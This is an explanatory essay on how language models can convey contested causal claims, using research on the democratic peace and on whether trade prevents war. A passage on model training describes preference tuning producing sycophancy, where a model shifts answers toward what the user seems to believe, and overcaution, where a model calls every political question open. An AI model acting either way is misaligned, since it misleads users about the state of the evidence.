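# How language models should convey contested causal claims from social science: the causes of war and peace as a test case

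## What is being asked when someone asks what causes war

Political scientists have long studied the causes of war, especially in international relations, the study of how states deal with one another. People now also ask language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, about these causes. A user might ask whether democracies fight each other, whether trade prevents war, or whether inequality leads to civil war. Each question concerns a contested causal claim, which is a claim that one thing causes another and that informed researchers disagree about after examining the evidence.

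A popular answer is that democracies do not go to war with one another. Researchers mostly agree that such wars have been rare, but they dispute whether democracy prevents them or whether wealth, alliances, American power or settled borders explain the pattern.

Many people think trade makes war less likely because countries that do business together have too much to lose by fighting. Researchers disagree about whether trade has this effect, under which conditions, and how much of the correlation between trade and peace arises because countries already at peace trade more.

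Statistical studies conflict on the popular view that a wide gap between rich and poor drives people to revolt. Their results depend largely on whether they measure inequality between individuals or between ethnic and religious groups.

### Why the causes of war are hard to establish

Suppose countries that trade heavily with each other fight less often than countries that trade little. That would be an association, which means that two things occur together more or less often than chance would produce. Trade causes peace only if changing the amount of trade would change the likelihood of war, so that two hostile neighbours who doubled their trade would become less likely to fight as a result.

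Medical researchers use randomized experiments to test whether an association is causal. They randomly choose which patients receive a drug, so the two groups differ only in the drug and by chance. Researchers can't randomly choose which states become democracies, so, as Imai and Lo (2021) acknowledge in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, they can never rule out a confounder, a third factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. American protection, for example, may have helped democracies survive after 1945 and also kept America's allies from fighting each other. Democracy and peace would then go together even if neither affected the other. Imai and Lo reduce this doubt by calculating how strong a confounder would need to be to explain away the association between democracy and peace.

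Some confounders do not appear in any data set. King (2001), in *Proper Nouns and Methodological Propriety*, gives the example of historical animosity between two countries, which probably predates their present governments, correlates with how democratic they are, and affects the chance of conflict. King notes that even with data on military strength, alliances, trade and type of government, we would probably still expect Iran and Iraq to clash more than the United States and Mexico. The estimated effect of democracy can depend heavily on how a model adjusts for such confounders. In one study King reviewed, a standard model estimated that a dispute was 1.8 times as likely when democracy declined, while a model that gave each pair of countries its own baseline showed no effect. King thought the second model was also inadequate, because it drops every pair that never had a dispute.

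The supposed outcome can also influence the supposed cause, which is called reverse causation. For example, the threat of war reduces trade because firms hesitate to sign long contracts in a country their own may soon be fighting. A researcher who looked only at the totals for trade and war could mistake this for trade preventing war.

Wars are also rare, which makes them hard to study statistically. Researchers usually work with dyads, or pairs of states, and record each pair once a year, so Britain and West Germany in 1960 make one dyad-year. A common definition of war requires at least 1,000 battle deaths within twelve months. Lopez and Johnson (2017), in *The Determinants of War in International Relations*, put its frequency at about one in 14,000 dyads a year. Some 190 states make roughly 18,000 pairs, so at that rate only one or two pairs would be at war in a typical year. According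 to King and Zeng (2001), in *Explaining Rare Events in International Relations*, the fear of having too few wars to study has led researchers to build data sets with enormous numbers of observations but few, and poor, measures of what might explain conflict.

Researchers can get around the shortage of wars by counting smaller clashes. A militarized interstate dispute is a threat, display or use of force by one state against another, and most fall short of war. In the Cod Wars, for example, British frigates and Icelandic patrol boats confronted each other over fishing grounds, and almost nobody died. The standard list, the Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, covers 1816 to 2014. But even disputes are rare. Of the 3,075 pairs of states in the post-war data that King examined, 2,877 had no dispute, and 116 of the remaining 198 had exactly one. Counting disputes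 also changes the question, because what deters a stand-off over fishing grounds may not deter an invasion.

Most suspected causes of war change slowly, and several tend to change together. Britain and West Germany account for forty dyad-years between 1950 and 1989, and both were democracies throughout. Over that period they also grew richer, traded more with each other, joined the same institutions and relied on the same American security guarantee. Their peace is consistent with every one of the rival explanations, so these forty observations do little to distinguish between them.

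Many statistical methods also treat each case as a separate piece of evidence, but what one state does can depend on what other states do. Cranmer and Desmarais (2015), in *A Critique of Dyadic Design*, give the example of 1939, when Germany invaded Poland and Britain went to war with Germany, citing the invasion as its main reason. A standard dyadic analysis assumes that the two events were unrelated, beyond what its few control variables capture. It also counts the two world wars as more than 500 separate wars, which make up over half of its total for the twentieth century.

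Ignoring such links makes results look more certain than they are. Take the average of two figures, American trade with Britain and American trade with France, and suppose that each has a variance (a measure of how much it fluctuates) of 1. If the two figures are unrelated, the variance of their average is ¼(1 + 1) = 0.5. But an American recession affects both. If their correlation is 0.5, this adds ½ × 0.5 = 0.25, and the true variance is 0.75. *Dyadic Clustering in International Relations* (Carlson, Incerti and Aronow, 2021), which uses the same trade example, re-analysed dyadic studies published in the journal *International Organization* between January 2014 and January 2020. The published standard errors, which express the uncertainty around an estimate, were on average about half as large as the corrected ones. After correction, 67% of the statistically significant findings remained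 significant. The correction covers only pairs that share a country, so the real uncertainty may be larger still.

Two studies can also disagree because they answer different questions. The estimand is the exact quantity a study tries to estimate, defined by its cause, outcome, cases and comparison. *What Is Your Estimand?* argues that researchers should state it in precise terms that do not depend on any statistical model. "The effect of democracy on peace" is too vague, but it could be made precise as "the yearly chance of a militarized dispute between two neighbouring democracies, minus the chance between two neighbouring autocracies". Whether the effect is expressed in relative or absolute terms also matters. A doubled risk, King points out, may mean a rise from one in a billion to two in a billion, or from 40% to 80%. Doubling the average rate that Lopez and Johnson give would take a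 pair of states from one chance in 14,000 to one in 7,000.

Researchers know more about the conditions that accompany war than about what would happen if someone changed them. Lopez and Johnson describe the evidence on risk factors as usually correlational. To get closer to causes, researchers combine statistics with game theory, experiments on individuals, and archival work that traces each decision in a single crisis.

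### The literature, the experts and the public

A model's answer to one of these questions might match any of three bodies of belief. One is the literature, which is the published research on a question, weighted by quality. The weighting is necessary because papers are often not independent. *Relax, Tensors Are Here* (2015) notes that virtually all quantitative research on conflict between pairs of states has used one database, the Correlates of War dispute data, and that many of the studies share nearly the same design. Twenty such papers that agree may provide little more evidence than one.

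Expert opinion is what specialists say they believe when asked. It should be close to the published literature, but the two can differ because specialists hear about failed studies that no journal published and have schools of thought and reputations to defend.

Popular opinion is what the general public or the press tends to believe. For example, the newspaper columnist Thomas Friedman wrote in a 1999 book that no two countries had fought a war with each other once both had a McDonald's. NATO bombed Yugoslavia, which had McDonald's restaurants, shortly after the book came out, but his claim is still far better known than any regression on trade and conflict.

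### How a language model comes to have an answer

A model's answers begin in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. If many of those documents explain war in the same way, the model learns to produce that explanation easily.

Most leading companies do not publish what is in their training data. Developers who do publish it report mostly web pages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives 76.1% web pages, 13.6% academic documents and 0.04% Wikipedia and Wikibooks. *OPEN-1B* (2026) gives a web share of roughly 80%. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives 69.91% web text and 16.69% academic papers for the first and longest stage of training. By the last stage, the web share drops to 10.49%, but the share of papers also drops, to 5.94%.

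These are shares of everything, from recipes to chemistry, so they do not reveal how much of the text about war comes from researchers. A web page may also be a careful summary by a political scientist. Still, some details of how the Olmo developers prepared their text suggest why popular accounts could do well:

- They removed duplicates, and exact copies alone made up 67% of the web documents at that stage. This stops one viral article from counting a thousand times, but a thousand writers who put the same idea in their own words all stay in.
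- Their crawler for academic papers did not bypass paywalls. A journal article behind one can reach the model only through a free copy, or through what other people wrote about it.
- They trained the filter that scores web pages for quality partly on ELI5, a collection of answers from a Reddit forum whose name is short for "Explain like I'm five". Such a filter probably favours clear explanations, and it does not check whether they are right.

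After pretraining, developers tune the model to answer questions, first with example answers and then, commonly, with human preferences. People compare two answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they chose. Another model often makes these comparisons in place of people. Few of the people comparing answers are likely to know conflict research, and even a specialist would struggle to check a claim about pairs of states in a few minutes. They may pick the answer that sounds more confident or agrees with what they already thought. Over many comparisons this can produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user seems to believe. Someone who asks "Why does trade prevent war?" seems to believe that it does, so the model may agree. If raters instead reward caution on anything political, the model may call every question open, including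 the parts that researchers have largely settled.

Many chatbots can also search the web and write their answer from the pages they find. They need to do this for recent events. The web text behind *Olmo 3*, for example, stops at the end of 2024, and conflicts between states rose sharply in 2025. But search engines often rank news and encyclopedias above journal articles, and even good pages can disagree. *UCDP* (2026), a release from Uppsala University's conflict data programme, reports eight conflicts between states in 2025, the most since its records begin in 1946. *Global trends in armed conflict*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports six. Different counting rules presumably explain the gap, but a model that retrieves only one of the pages is likely to state its number as fact. Search also favours whatever is in the news. A user who asks whether trade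 prevents war may get commentary on the latest fighting, but one bad year is weak evidence about an effect that researchers estimate over decades.

### What a good answer has to do

A good answer accurately conveys the evidence, how uncertain the claim remains, and how informed people disagree. For the question about democracies, it would report that wars between them have been rare, indicate how sure anyone can be that democracy is the reason, and name the rival explanations and roughly how much support each has.

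These aims conflict in a short answer. Many readers will take the cause as proven if the answer opens with the pattern, but opening with the doubts may lead them to conclude that nobody knows anything, even though the rarity of such wars is fairly well established. Listing every school of thought represents the disagreement faithfully but can create false balance, where positions are presented as equally supported when the evidence or the experts favour one. Leaving out the minority school avoids this problem but hides the dispute.

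A probability alone doesn't show how far specialists agree. A model could answer that there is a 70% probability that democracy causes peace. This states the uncertainty clearly, but the figure could mean that every specialist is 70% sure, or that seven in ten are certain of the claim and the other three reject it outright. A reader deciding how far to trust the answer would want to know which.

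## Separating the claims inside a theory: do democracies keep peace with each other?

The democratic peace is the theory that democracies do not fight each other. Imai and Lo quote a description of it as "the closest thing we have to an empirical law" in international relations. That description fits the observation that wars between democracies are rare. A chatbot that repeats it to someone who asked whether democracy prevents war has not answered the question, which is about what causes peace and not only how often democracies fight each other.

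The first step towards an accurate answer is to split the theory into claims that deserve different amounts of confidence. A simple test is to ask whether one statement could be true while another was false. Wars between democracies could be rare, for example, even if democracy had nothing to do with it. Applied to the democratic peace, the test gives seven claims:

- Wars between democracies have been rare.
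- Pairs of democracies fight less than other pairs that resemble them in wealth, distance, power and so on.
- Democracy is the reason they fight less.
- A particular feature of democracy, such as the reluctance of voters, produces the effect.
- A democracy is more peaceful than other states, whoever it is dealing with.
- A world with more democracies has fewer wars.
- Governments can bring about peace by promoting democracy abroad.

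### The pattern, and whether chance could produce it

Dean Babst published the first count in 1964. According to *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025), a brief from Stanford University's Democracy Action Lab, he checked a list of 116 major wars from 1789 to 1941 and found none between independent countries with elected governments. Later researchers have mostly confirmed the pattern with better data.

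Whether the possible exceptions count depends on how "war" and "democracy" are defined. Britain declared war on democratic Finland in 1941, though the two hardly fought. India and Pakistan both had elected governments when they fought over Kargil in 1999. John Owen, whose work the Stanford brief summarises, argues that the War of 1812 and the Spanish-American War are not exceptions because the two sides did not see each other as liberal democracies, or lacked genuinely liberal features. He may be right about both wars, but if a country stops counting as a democracy once its enemy sees it as something else, almost any war can be explained away. Researchers therefore need to settle the definition before they count exceptions.

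A bigger worry is that wars are rare between all kinds of states, so the absence of wars between democracies could be due to chance. *Political Competition and the Initiation of International Conflict* (Goldsmith, Semenovich and colleagues, 2017) uses data for 1951 to 2006 that contain about a million dyad-years, with each pair of states listed twice, once for each possible attacker. The possible attacker is a democracy in 37% of them. As a rough estimate, if democracies were paired at random, both states would be democracies in about 14% of cases (0.37 × 0.37), or some 70,000 of the half a million separate dyad-years. At Lopez and Johnson's average of one war per 14,000 dyad-years, we would expect about five wars between democracies. If wars broke out independently, the chance of seeing none would be e⁻⁵, or 0.7%.

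But five is probably too high, because the two world wars account for over half of the twentieth century's wars between pairs of states. Without them, the expected number falls to about 2.5, and the chance of seeing none rises to 8%. Many pairs of democracies, such as Portugal and New Zealand, are also far apart and would have had little to fight about under any government. If this halves the expected number again, the chance of no wars is 29%. The absence of wars between democracies in the nineteenth century is even weaker evidence, because there were few of them then.

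So the record of wars alone can't exclude chance with much confidence. Smaller clashes help here because there are many more of them.

### Comparing similar pairs

Some of the best evidence on these clashes comes from critics of the theory. Campbell, Cranmer and Desmarais (2018), in *Triangulating War*, analysed militarized disputes between 1816 and 2001. They began with conventional controls, including geographical proximity, military capabilities, alliances and years since the pair's last clash. The coefficient for joint democracy was −0.76, so the odds of a dispute between two democracies were about 0.47 times those for a pair with mixed regimes (e^−0.76 ≈ 0.47). For fatal disputes, the odds were about 0.40 times as high. The confidence intervals for both coefficients excluded zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

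Control variables can only account for things researchers have measured. In 2001, Donald Green, Soo Yeon Kim and David Yoon therefore used fixed effects, which give each pair of states its own baseline. This method compares, for example, France and Germany in years when both were democracies with the same pair in other years, which removes the effect of anything constant about the two countries. Of the studies King reviewed, theirs was the one in which the association between democracy and peace disappeared.

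This method drops pairs of countries that never had a dispute. Those pairs were more likely to be democratic, so their peace was not counted as evidence that democracy prevents conflict. In *Clear and Clean*, Oneal and Russett (2001) replied that the association survives even with fixed effects when the data cover a longer period, from 1886 to 1992, which gives more pairs time to change regimes and to have disputes. Political scientists were still revisiting the comparison with newer data and methods in 2026.

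The reply is fairly convincing. Fixed effects estimate the effect of democracy only for pairs of countries that have clashed and changed regime, and the post-war data contain too few such pairs to show that democracy has no effect. But much of the evidence comes from comparing different pairs with each other, so a confounder could still be responsible for the pattern.

### How strong a confounder would have to be

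Imai and Lo instead calculate how strong a confounder would have to be to explain away the link between democracy and peace. Their method goes back to Jerome Cornfield, a statistician who in 1959 defended the finding that smoking causes lung cancer. Smokers developed the disease about nine times as often as non-smokers, and sceptics suggested that some inherited trait might cause both smoking and cancer. Cornfield showed that, to explain the whole difference, such a trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

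The same reasoning works for war. Suppose that democracy has no effect and that unsettled borders fully explain why democratic pairs fight less. Let *b* be the share of democratic pairs with an unsettled border, and *a* the share of other pairs with one. In the extreme case, only pairs with unsettled borders fight, at some rate *w*. The war rates are then *aw* for other pairs and *bw* for democratic pairs, and their ratio is *a*/*b*. If pairs with settled borders sometimes fight too, the ratio can only be smaller. So if other pairs fight *R* times as often as democratic pairs, two requirements called the Cornfield conditions must hold. Unsettled borders must be at least *R* times as common among other pairs as among democratic pairs and, by similar reasoning, an unsettled border must multiply the risk of war by at least *R*.

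With one of the codings of democracy that Imai and Lo used, *R* for war is about 47, or about five times the figure for smoking. This is why they describe the democratic peace as at least five times as robust as the link between smoking and lung cancer.

They also describe the required confounder as 47 times more prevalent in democratic pairs than in others, which can mislead. A factor found in more than about 2% of other pairs could not be 47 times as common in democratic pairs, because no share can exceed 100%. Yet a common factor can still be a confounder if it prevents war, because its effect then depends on how often it is missing. Suppose 99% of democratic pairs have settled borders, against 50% of other pairs. Settled borders are then only about twice as common in democratic pairs, but unsettled borders are 50 times as common in other pairs. If only pairs with unsettled borders fought,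 and democracy had no effect, other pairs would still fight 50 times as often as democratic ones. That scenario is still demanding, but critics have in mind this kind of explanation, in which nearly all democracies share some condition that prevents war.

The comparison with smoking has other weaknesses. It applies only to war. With the same coding, *R* is 2.55 for all militarized disputes and 2.71 for deadly ones, well below the nine for smoking. It also depends on very few events. In Imai and Lo's breakdown by decade from the 1950s to the early 1990s, democracies fought wars with each other only in the 1970s, so the ratio for war is infinite in every other decade. If the figure of 47 rests on a single war, a second would have cut it to about 24. Researchers on smoking had thousands of deaths to count, and they could also show that the risk was higher for heavier smokers and fell after people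 quit.

A stricter version of the test combines the two conditions. If the confounder is *p* times as common in one group and multiplies the risk by *q*, the largest ratio it can produce is *pq*/(*p* + *q* − 1). Both *p* and *q* would have to be around 95 to explain a ratio of 47, but about 4.5 each would be enough to explain the ratio of 2.55 for disputes. A confounder of that size is much easier to imagine.

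Imai and Lo's appendix contains some exceptions, all for disputes and none for war. In the 1980s, *R* for disputes was only 1.36 with one coding. Financial openness differed by a factor of 1.38 between the two groups and had a 2.48-fold association with disputes, so it met both Cornfield conditions. It failed the stricter test because together these figures can produce a ratio of at most 1.20. When Imai and Lo divided the data by region, they found three factors that met both tests: GDP in North America, dependence on trade in the Middle East, and similarity of foreign-policy interests in South America. With one coding, pairs of democracies in Africa and the Middle East had disputes at almost twice the rate of other pairs there. These regions had few pairs of democracies at the time, so the ratios are unstable. Still, they are a reason not to describe the peace as equally strong everywhere.

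Even a very large threshold doesn't rule out every other explanation. Imai and Lo compare known factors with it one at a time, but several could act together. Three independent factors that each made other pairs 3.6 times as likely to fight would together produce a ratio of about 47. The method also doesn't address reverse causation, the possibility that peace helps countries become and stay democratic. The result is good evidence that no single, ordinary confounder explains why democracies have fought each other so rarely, but weaker evidence that democracy is the cause.

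### Settled borders, shared interests and common enemies

Douglas Gibler's theory of a territorial peace is one of the challenges that Goldsmith and colleagues call potent. A state that fears losing territory tends to keep a large army and concentrate power in its leaders, which makes democracy difficult. Once neighbours have settled their borders, they have less to fight over and less need to concentrate power at home. In this theory, settled borders produce both peace and democracy. In Gibler's analyses of neighbouring states, joint democracy no longer predicts conflict once measures of stable borders are included. Other researchers have found that the explanation does not extend to states without a common border, though this matters less because neighbours do much of the fighting. However, if democracy helps neighbours settle their borders, controlling for borders hides part of democracy's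 effect on peace.

Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa attribute the low rate of war between democracies to the Cold War, which gave many of them the same enemy and the same alliances. Imai and Lo tested a related idea, that protection by a great power explains the peace. Pairs of states with and without a defensive alliance with a great power differed in their rate of disputes by a factor of only about 1.34. With the same coding of democracy, a confounder would need a factor of at least 2.38 to explain the whole association, so these alliances can't explain it on their own. But a formal treaty is a crude measure of shared interests, because states can have a common enemy without signing one.

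Campbell and colleagues look for common enemies in the disputes themselves. They treat all the disputes in a year as a network, in which states are points and disputes are lines between them. Their model estimates how likely the observed network is compared with every other network the same states could have formed:

P(*N*) = exp(*θ*′*h*(*N*)) / Σ exp(*θ*′*h*(*N\**))

Here *h* counts features of the network and *θ* is the vector of their weights. In one feature, two states with the same type of regime each fight a third state of the opposite type, as Britain and the United States did against Nazi Germany. In another, the first two states also fight each other. Campbell and colleagues expected the second arrangement to be very rare, because it makes little sense to attack a state that is weakening your enemy.

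The data fit this expectation, and the results no longer showed a democratic peace. With both features in the model, the coefficient for joint democracy rose from −0.76 to +3.44, which, taken at face value, would mean that democracies are especially likely to fight each other. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the central finding of three decades of research is spurious.

The coefficients do not support such a strong conclusion. As the coefficient for joint democracy rose, the model's baseline, which describes pairs with mixed regimes, fell from 0.12 to −4.02. Adding the two gives a pair of democracies −0.64 in the first model (0.12 − 0.76) and −0.58 in the second (−4.02 + 3.44), so the estimate for two democracies with no common enemy hardly changed. The estimate for mixed pairs fell because the network features now account for many of the disputes between democracies and autocracies.

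Campbell and colleagues also argue that states with similar regimes tend to share interests, which makes them more likely to take on the same opponents. If so, democracy leads states to oppose the same autocracies, and this keeps them from fighting each other. Common enemies are then a mediator, a step through which the cause has its effect, and controlling for a mediator hides the part of the effect that passes through it. Their evidence is a good reason to doubt that norms or voters alone explain the peace, but it doesn't show that democracy is irrelevant.

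### Why democracies might avoid fighting each other

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms. Bruce Russett suggested that democracies extend their habit of settling conflicts by compromise to other states that share it. He also argued that checks and balances slow the decision to fight and give diplomats more time. James Fearon argued that voters punish leaders who back down from threats, so democratic leaders threaten only when they mean it, and their opponents take them seriously. Goldsmith and colleagues emphasise political competition, arguing that a leader who faces a strong opposition would struggle to defend an attack on another democracy as legitimate, necessary and winnable. Their example is Peru, which never started a conflict with democratic Ecuador when political competition in Peru was high.

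Historical case studies have given these explanations little support. Christopher Layne examined four crises in which democracies came close to war, including the Anglo-American disputes over the *Trent* in 1861 and the Venezuelan border in 1895. Democracy Action Lab reports that he found leaders weighing power and national interest, and little sign that the public or parliaments objected to fighting another democracy. Sebastian Rosato pointed out that democracies often break liberal norms. Defenders reply that the theories are about probabilities, so a few violations do not refute them. Four crises can't show what usually happens, but restraint between democracies should have been easiest to see in them. Critics have also found little evidence for Fearon's argument about voters.

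Survey experiments can test the role of public opinion more directly, because researchers can randomly vary what people read. Tomz and Weeks (2013), in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, did this with 1,273 American adults. Respondents read about a country that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months and had refused all requests to stop. Some read that it was a democracy and others that it was not. The researchers also varied whether it was an American ally and a major trading partner. Support for attacking its nuclear sites was 11.4 percentage points lower when the country was a democracy (95% confidence interval 5.9 to 17.0). About 1,000 of them later read the scenario again with the other type of regime, and the difference was 11.5 points. Respondents saw democracies as less threatening and attacking them as more immoral.

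The experiment randomizes the word "democracy", but the word may bring other things to mind. Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2024), in *Separate but Unequal*, argue that Americans who read it picture a mostly white country, and that this accounts for much of their restraint. They first reanalyzed the 2013 data, using questions about immigration and affirmative action as a rough measure of ethnocentrism, the belief that one's own cultural group is superior. They found that the difference between democracies and other states was larger among more ethnocentric respondents (p = 0.032), and they could not detect a difference among respondents at or below the median for ethnocentrism.

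They then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 1,626 adults read a similar scenario, and two-thirds of them also learned whether the country's population was mostly white or mostly non-white. Table 1 gives the effect of democracy on support for an attack, measured on a five-point scale.

| What respondents learned about race | Effect of democracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
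| Nothing | −0.31 | −0.59 to −0.03 |
| Mostly white | −0.31 | −0.61 to −0.02 |
| Mostly non-white | −0.19 | −0.48 to 0.09 |

The effect looks weaker for non-white countries (−0.19 compared with −0.31), but the difference was not statistically significant in the full sample, though it was among the more ethnocentric half. In a second experiment with 2,659 adults, the effect was −0.56 when race was not mentioned. Rathbun and colleagues calculate that describing the country as non-white reduced this effect by 45%.

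In *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, Tomz and Weeks (2025) reanalysed these experiments and rejected the conclusion. For race to explain the effect, the word "democracy" would have to make people think of a white population, and a white population would have to make them less willing to attack. They found little support for either step. In an earlier survey by other researchers, only 16% of people who read about a democracy guessed it was probably mostly white, compared with 6% for a non-democracy. In the first of the new experiments, the country's race had no significant effect on support for an attack (p = 0.15). Telling respondents the country was white should also have weakened the effect of democracy, by removing the supposed racial difference between democracies and other states, but the effect stayed the same. In the larger experiment, the reduction for non-white countries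 just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07).

Methodologists outside the dispute have explained part of it. In *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation*, Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why the effect of democracy can shrink when researchers specify a country's race. Respondents may have been guessing the country's race from its regime, or democracy may matter less to them when the country is non-white. The experiments can't separate the two without further assumptions. Aklin and colleagues propose asking a separate group of respondents what race they would guess.

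Rathbun and colleagues also found that English texts associate democracy with whiteness, but Tomz and Weeks reversed this result with a different list of racial terms. Kim (2026), in *Racialization of the democratic peace in foundational embedding models*, also criticises the original text analysis, but uses his own method to reach a conclusion similar to that of Rathbun and colleagues.

Tomz and Weeks are more convincing about the average respondent, though the p-value of 0.07 in the larger experiment does not rule out some effect of race. Either way, answering a survey about a hypothetical air strike is very different from deciding in cabinet whether to go to war. Goldsmith and colleagues also cite research in which Chinese citizens were less willing to attack a democracy. If people in autocracies share this reluctance, it can explain the peace between democracies only if democratic institutions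 give it more influence.

### Single democracies and the world as a whole

None of this implies that democracies are peaceful in general, a claim political scientists call monadic because it concerns one state at a time. In the data that Goldsmith and colleagues used, democracies started a crisis with a given other state in about 3 of every 10,000 years, and autocracies in about 5. But mixed regimes that leaned towards autocracy had about the same rate as democracies. *Dangerous Dyads Revisited* re-examines a well-known study in which Stuart Bremer found democracies to be more peaceful overall, and concludes that his result depends on how researchers measure democracy. Democracy Action Lab reports that Zeev Maoz and Nasrin Abdolali found no strong relationship between a country's regime and its involvement in conflict. Democracies may be somewhat less aggressive overall, but the evidence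 for this is much weaker than the evidence that they keep peace with each other.

A peace between democracies also doesn't mean that each new democracy makes the world more peaceful. Imagine ten autocracies that become democracies one by one. The first to change forms a mixed pair with each of the other nine, and mixed pairs are the most likely to clash. In the conventional model that Campbell and colleagues estimated, the odds of a dispute were about 0.73 times those of a mixed pair for two autocracies, and 0.47 times for two democracies. If those differences were causal, disputes among the ten states would peak about 15% above their starting level when four were democracies, and would fall below that level only when the eighth became one.

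The historical evidence is limited but points in a similar direction. Maoz and Abdolali found more conflicts in periods with a larger share of democratic pairs, though fewer of them became wars. But researchers have only one world to observe, and much else changed as democracy spread.

### From the theory to policy

The claim that promoting democracy brings peace depends on several of the other claims. It also requires that outside pressure produce a lasting democracy and that the process not cause conflicts that outweigh the benefit. Suppose someone is 80% sure that joint democracy prevents war and, if it does, 50% sure that a particular programme would create a stable democracy. They can be at most 40% sure that the programme would bring peace in this way. A country may also stop partway to democracy. In Goldsmith and colleagues' data, regimes that lean towards democracy without reaching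 it started crises about as often as autocracies did.

The Democracy Action Lab brief is a useful test of how well a summary separates these claims, since a model might well retrieve it. The brief describes the pattern as robust and the mechanisms as unsettled, and both judgements fit the evidence. It also states clearly that the theory is about pairs of states, not about how peaceful individual democracies are. It mentions that the theory has encouraged investment in democracy promotion but cites no evidence that such programmes have led to peace.

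The brief states the cause too confidently. It reports that the most sophisticated statistical analysis supports democracy as "a primary determinant" of peace between similarly democratic states. It relies mainly on Imai and Lo for this claim, and repeats the figure of 47 and the comparison with smoking without mentioning that the ratios for lesser disputes are far lower. Its other recent source also reports an association, between higher levels of democracy and fewer disputes. The brief covers Layne's case studies and Erik Gartzke's argument that capitalism explains the peace, but not the debate over fixed effects, the territorial peace or the network studies. A model that relied on the brief alone would probably describe the pattern correctly but overstate how sure researchers can be about the reason for it.

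Table 2 sets out where each claim stands.

| Claim | Best evidence | Best objection | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars between democracies have been rare | Counts of wars since 1789, with few or no clear cases | Wars are rare between all states, and some cases depend on how researchers define democracy | Well established |
| Pairs of democracies fight less than similar pairs | Odds of a dispute about half those of mixed pairs in the conventional model of Campbell and colleagues | The association disappeared in one study that gave each pair its own baseline | Well supported, though weaker in some regions |
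| Democracy is the reason | Imai and Lo: a single confounder would have to be extremely strong to explain the gap in wars | Several factors could act together, and settled borders may produce both peace and democracy | More likely than not for war, less certain for smaller disputes |
| A particular mechanism, such as public opinion, produces the effect | Tomz and Weeks: 11.4 points less support for attacking a democracy | Leaders in real crises seem to have weighed power and interest | Unsettled, with no agreed mechanism |
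| Democracies are more peaceful towards everyone | Somewhat fewer crises started than by autocracies | The result depends on how researchers measure democracy | Weak |
| More democracies mean fewer wars worldwide | Fewer conflicts became wars in periods with more democratic pairs | New democracies can create more mixed pairs, which clash most often | Uncertain |
| Promoting democracy brings peace | Mostly an inference from the claims above | Promotion may fail or leave a country with an unstable, half-democratic regime | Not established |

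## Handling causes that run both ways: does trade prevent war?

The commercial peace is the theory that trade between countries makes them less likely to fight each other. Montesquieu wrote in 1748 that "the natural effect of trade is to bring about peace", and the same hope led France and West Germany to pool their coal and steel industries after the Second World War.

Researchers disagree about whether the theory is right, but a chatbot that reports only this gives the user little help. The second step towards an accurate answer is to find out why studies disagree before reporting that they do. Two studies can reach opposite results because they measure trade differently, use different statistical methods, cover different countries or years, or test different theories. If they define trade differently, both may be right about what they measured. If one of them left out an important confounder,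 the other deserves more weight.

### How trade could prevent war or provoke it

The oldest argument is that war destroys trade, so countries that trade more have more to lose. Exporters who would lose customers may also lobby against war. And conquest may be less profitable than it used to be, because an invader can seize a mine but can't easily seize the investors, skills and foreign suppliers that a modern factory needs.

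*Investing in the Peace*, an article on capital markets and conflict, calls the usual account of how economic ties restrain states implausible. One problem is that if both sides fear losing trade, each can exploit the other's fear by demanding more, so the fear affects who gets the better deal but not necessarily whether they fight. An alternative is that markets make threats more believable, much as voters do in James Fearon's argument about democracies. Investors tend to pull their money out when a leader threatens war, so a leader who keeps threatening is probably serious, and the other side has a reason to compromise.

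Trade could also make war more likely. A country that imports its oil may go to war to secure the supply, and a country that depends heavily on one partner gives that partner a way to coerce it. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that the effect of trade depends on leaders' expectations of future trade. A dependent state that expects trade to continue has good reason to keep the peace, but if it expects its partner to cut off trade, it may attack while it is still strong.

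Copeland supports this with 40 cases involving great powers between 1790 and 1991. Morelli and Sonno (2017), in *On Economic Interdependence and War*, report that he found economic ties important in 30 of them. His own theory fitted almost all of these, while the theory that trade prevents war by making it costly fitted only about a tenth. But as Morelli and Sonno point out, he chose periods of conflict. If trade prevents wars, his list leaves out the cases where it worked and no crisis occurred.

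Theory alone can't settle whether trade makes conflict more or less likely. *Globalization and Peace* (Schneider and Barbieri, 1999) reports that the newest mathematical models at the time predicted that trade would have little effect on conflict, and that one important model predicted it could make conflict worse. Much of the statistical work it reviewed, by contrast, found that trade made conflict less likely.

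### How war can make trade look peaceful

Reverse causation could explain some of that statistical evidence, because conflict clearly reduces trade. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, measured the loss for 1950 to 2000 with a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them. In a year with a military conflict, trade was about 22% below the prediction in a simple version of the model and more than 35% below it in their preferred version. Trade took about 17 years to return to normal.

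Imagine, for example, 1,000 pairs of neighbouring countries for whom trade has no effect on war. Half would normally trade heavily and half lightly, and 10% of each group are at war in a given year. (The real figure is far lower, but 10% keeps the numbers round.) War cuts trade so much that 40 of the 50 warring pairs in the heavy-trading group fall into the light-trading group. Table 3 compares the true picture with what a researcher would see.

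| How the researcher sorts the pairs | Pairs | At war | Share at war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trade heavily | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| Normally trade lightly | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| Traded heavily this year | 460 | 10 | 2.2% |
| Traded lightly this year | 540 | 90 | 16.7% |

Judged by this year's trade, light traders look nearly eight times as likely to be at war, although trade prevented nothing.

Using trade figures from before the war may not remove the false effect, because firms may see a war coming and cut trade early. If 20 of the 50 heavy-trading pairs about to fight have already cut their trade a year earlier, the previous year's figures show wars in 6.3% of heavy traders (30 of 480) and 13.5% of light traders (70 of 520). The false effect is smaller but still large. Evidence that trade falls before wars is mixed. Martin and colleagues found that trade was below normal for three years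 before a conflict when they compared it with trade with the United States, but not when they compared it with trade with Switzerland.

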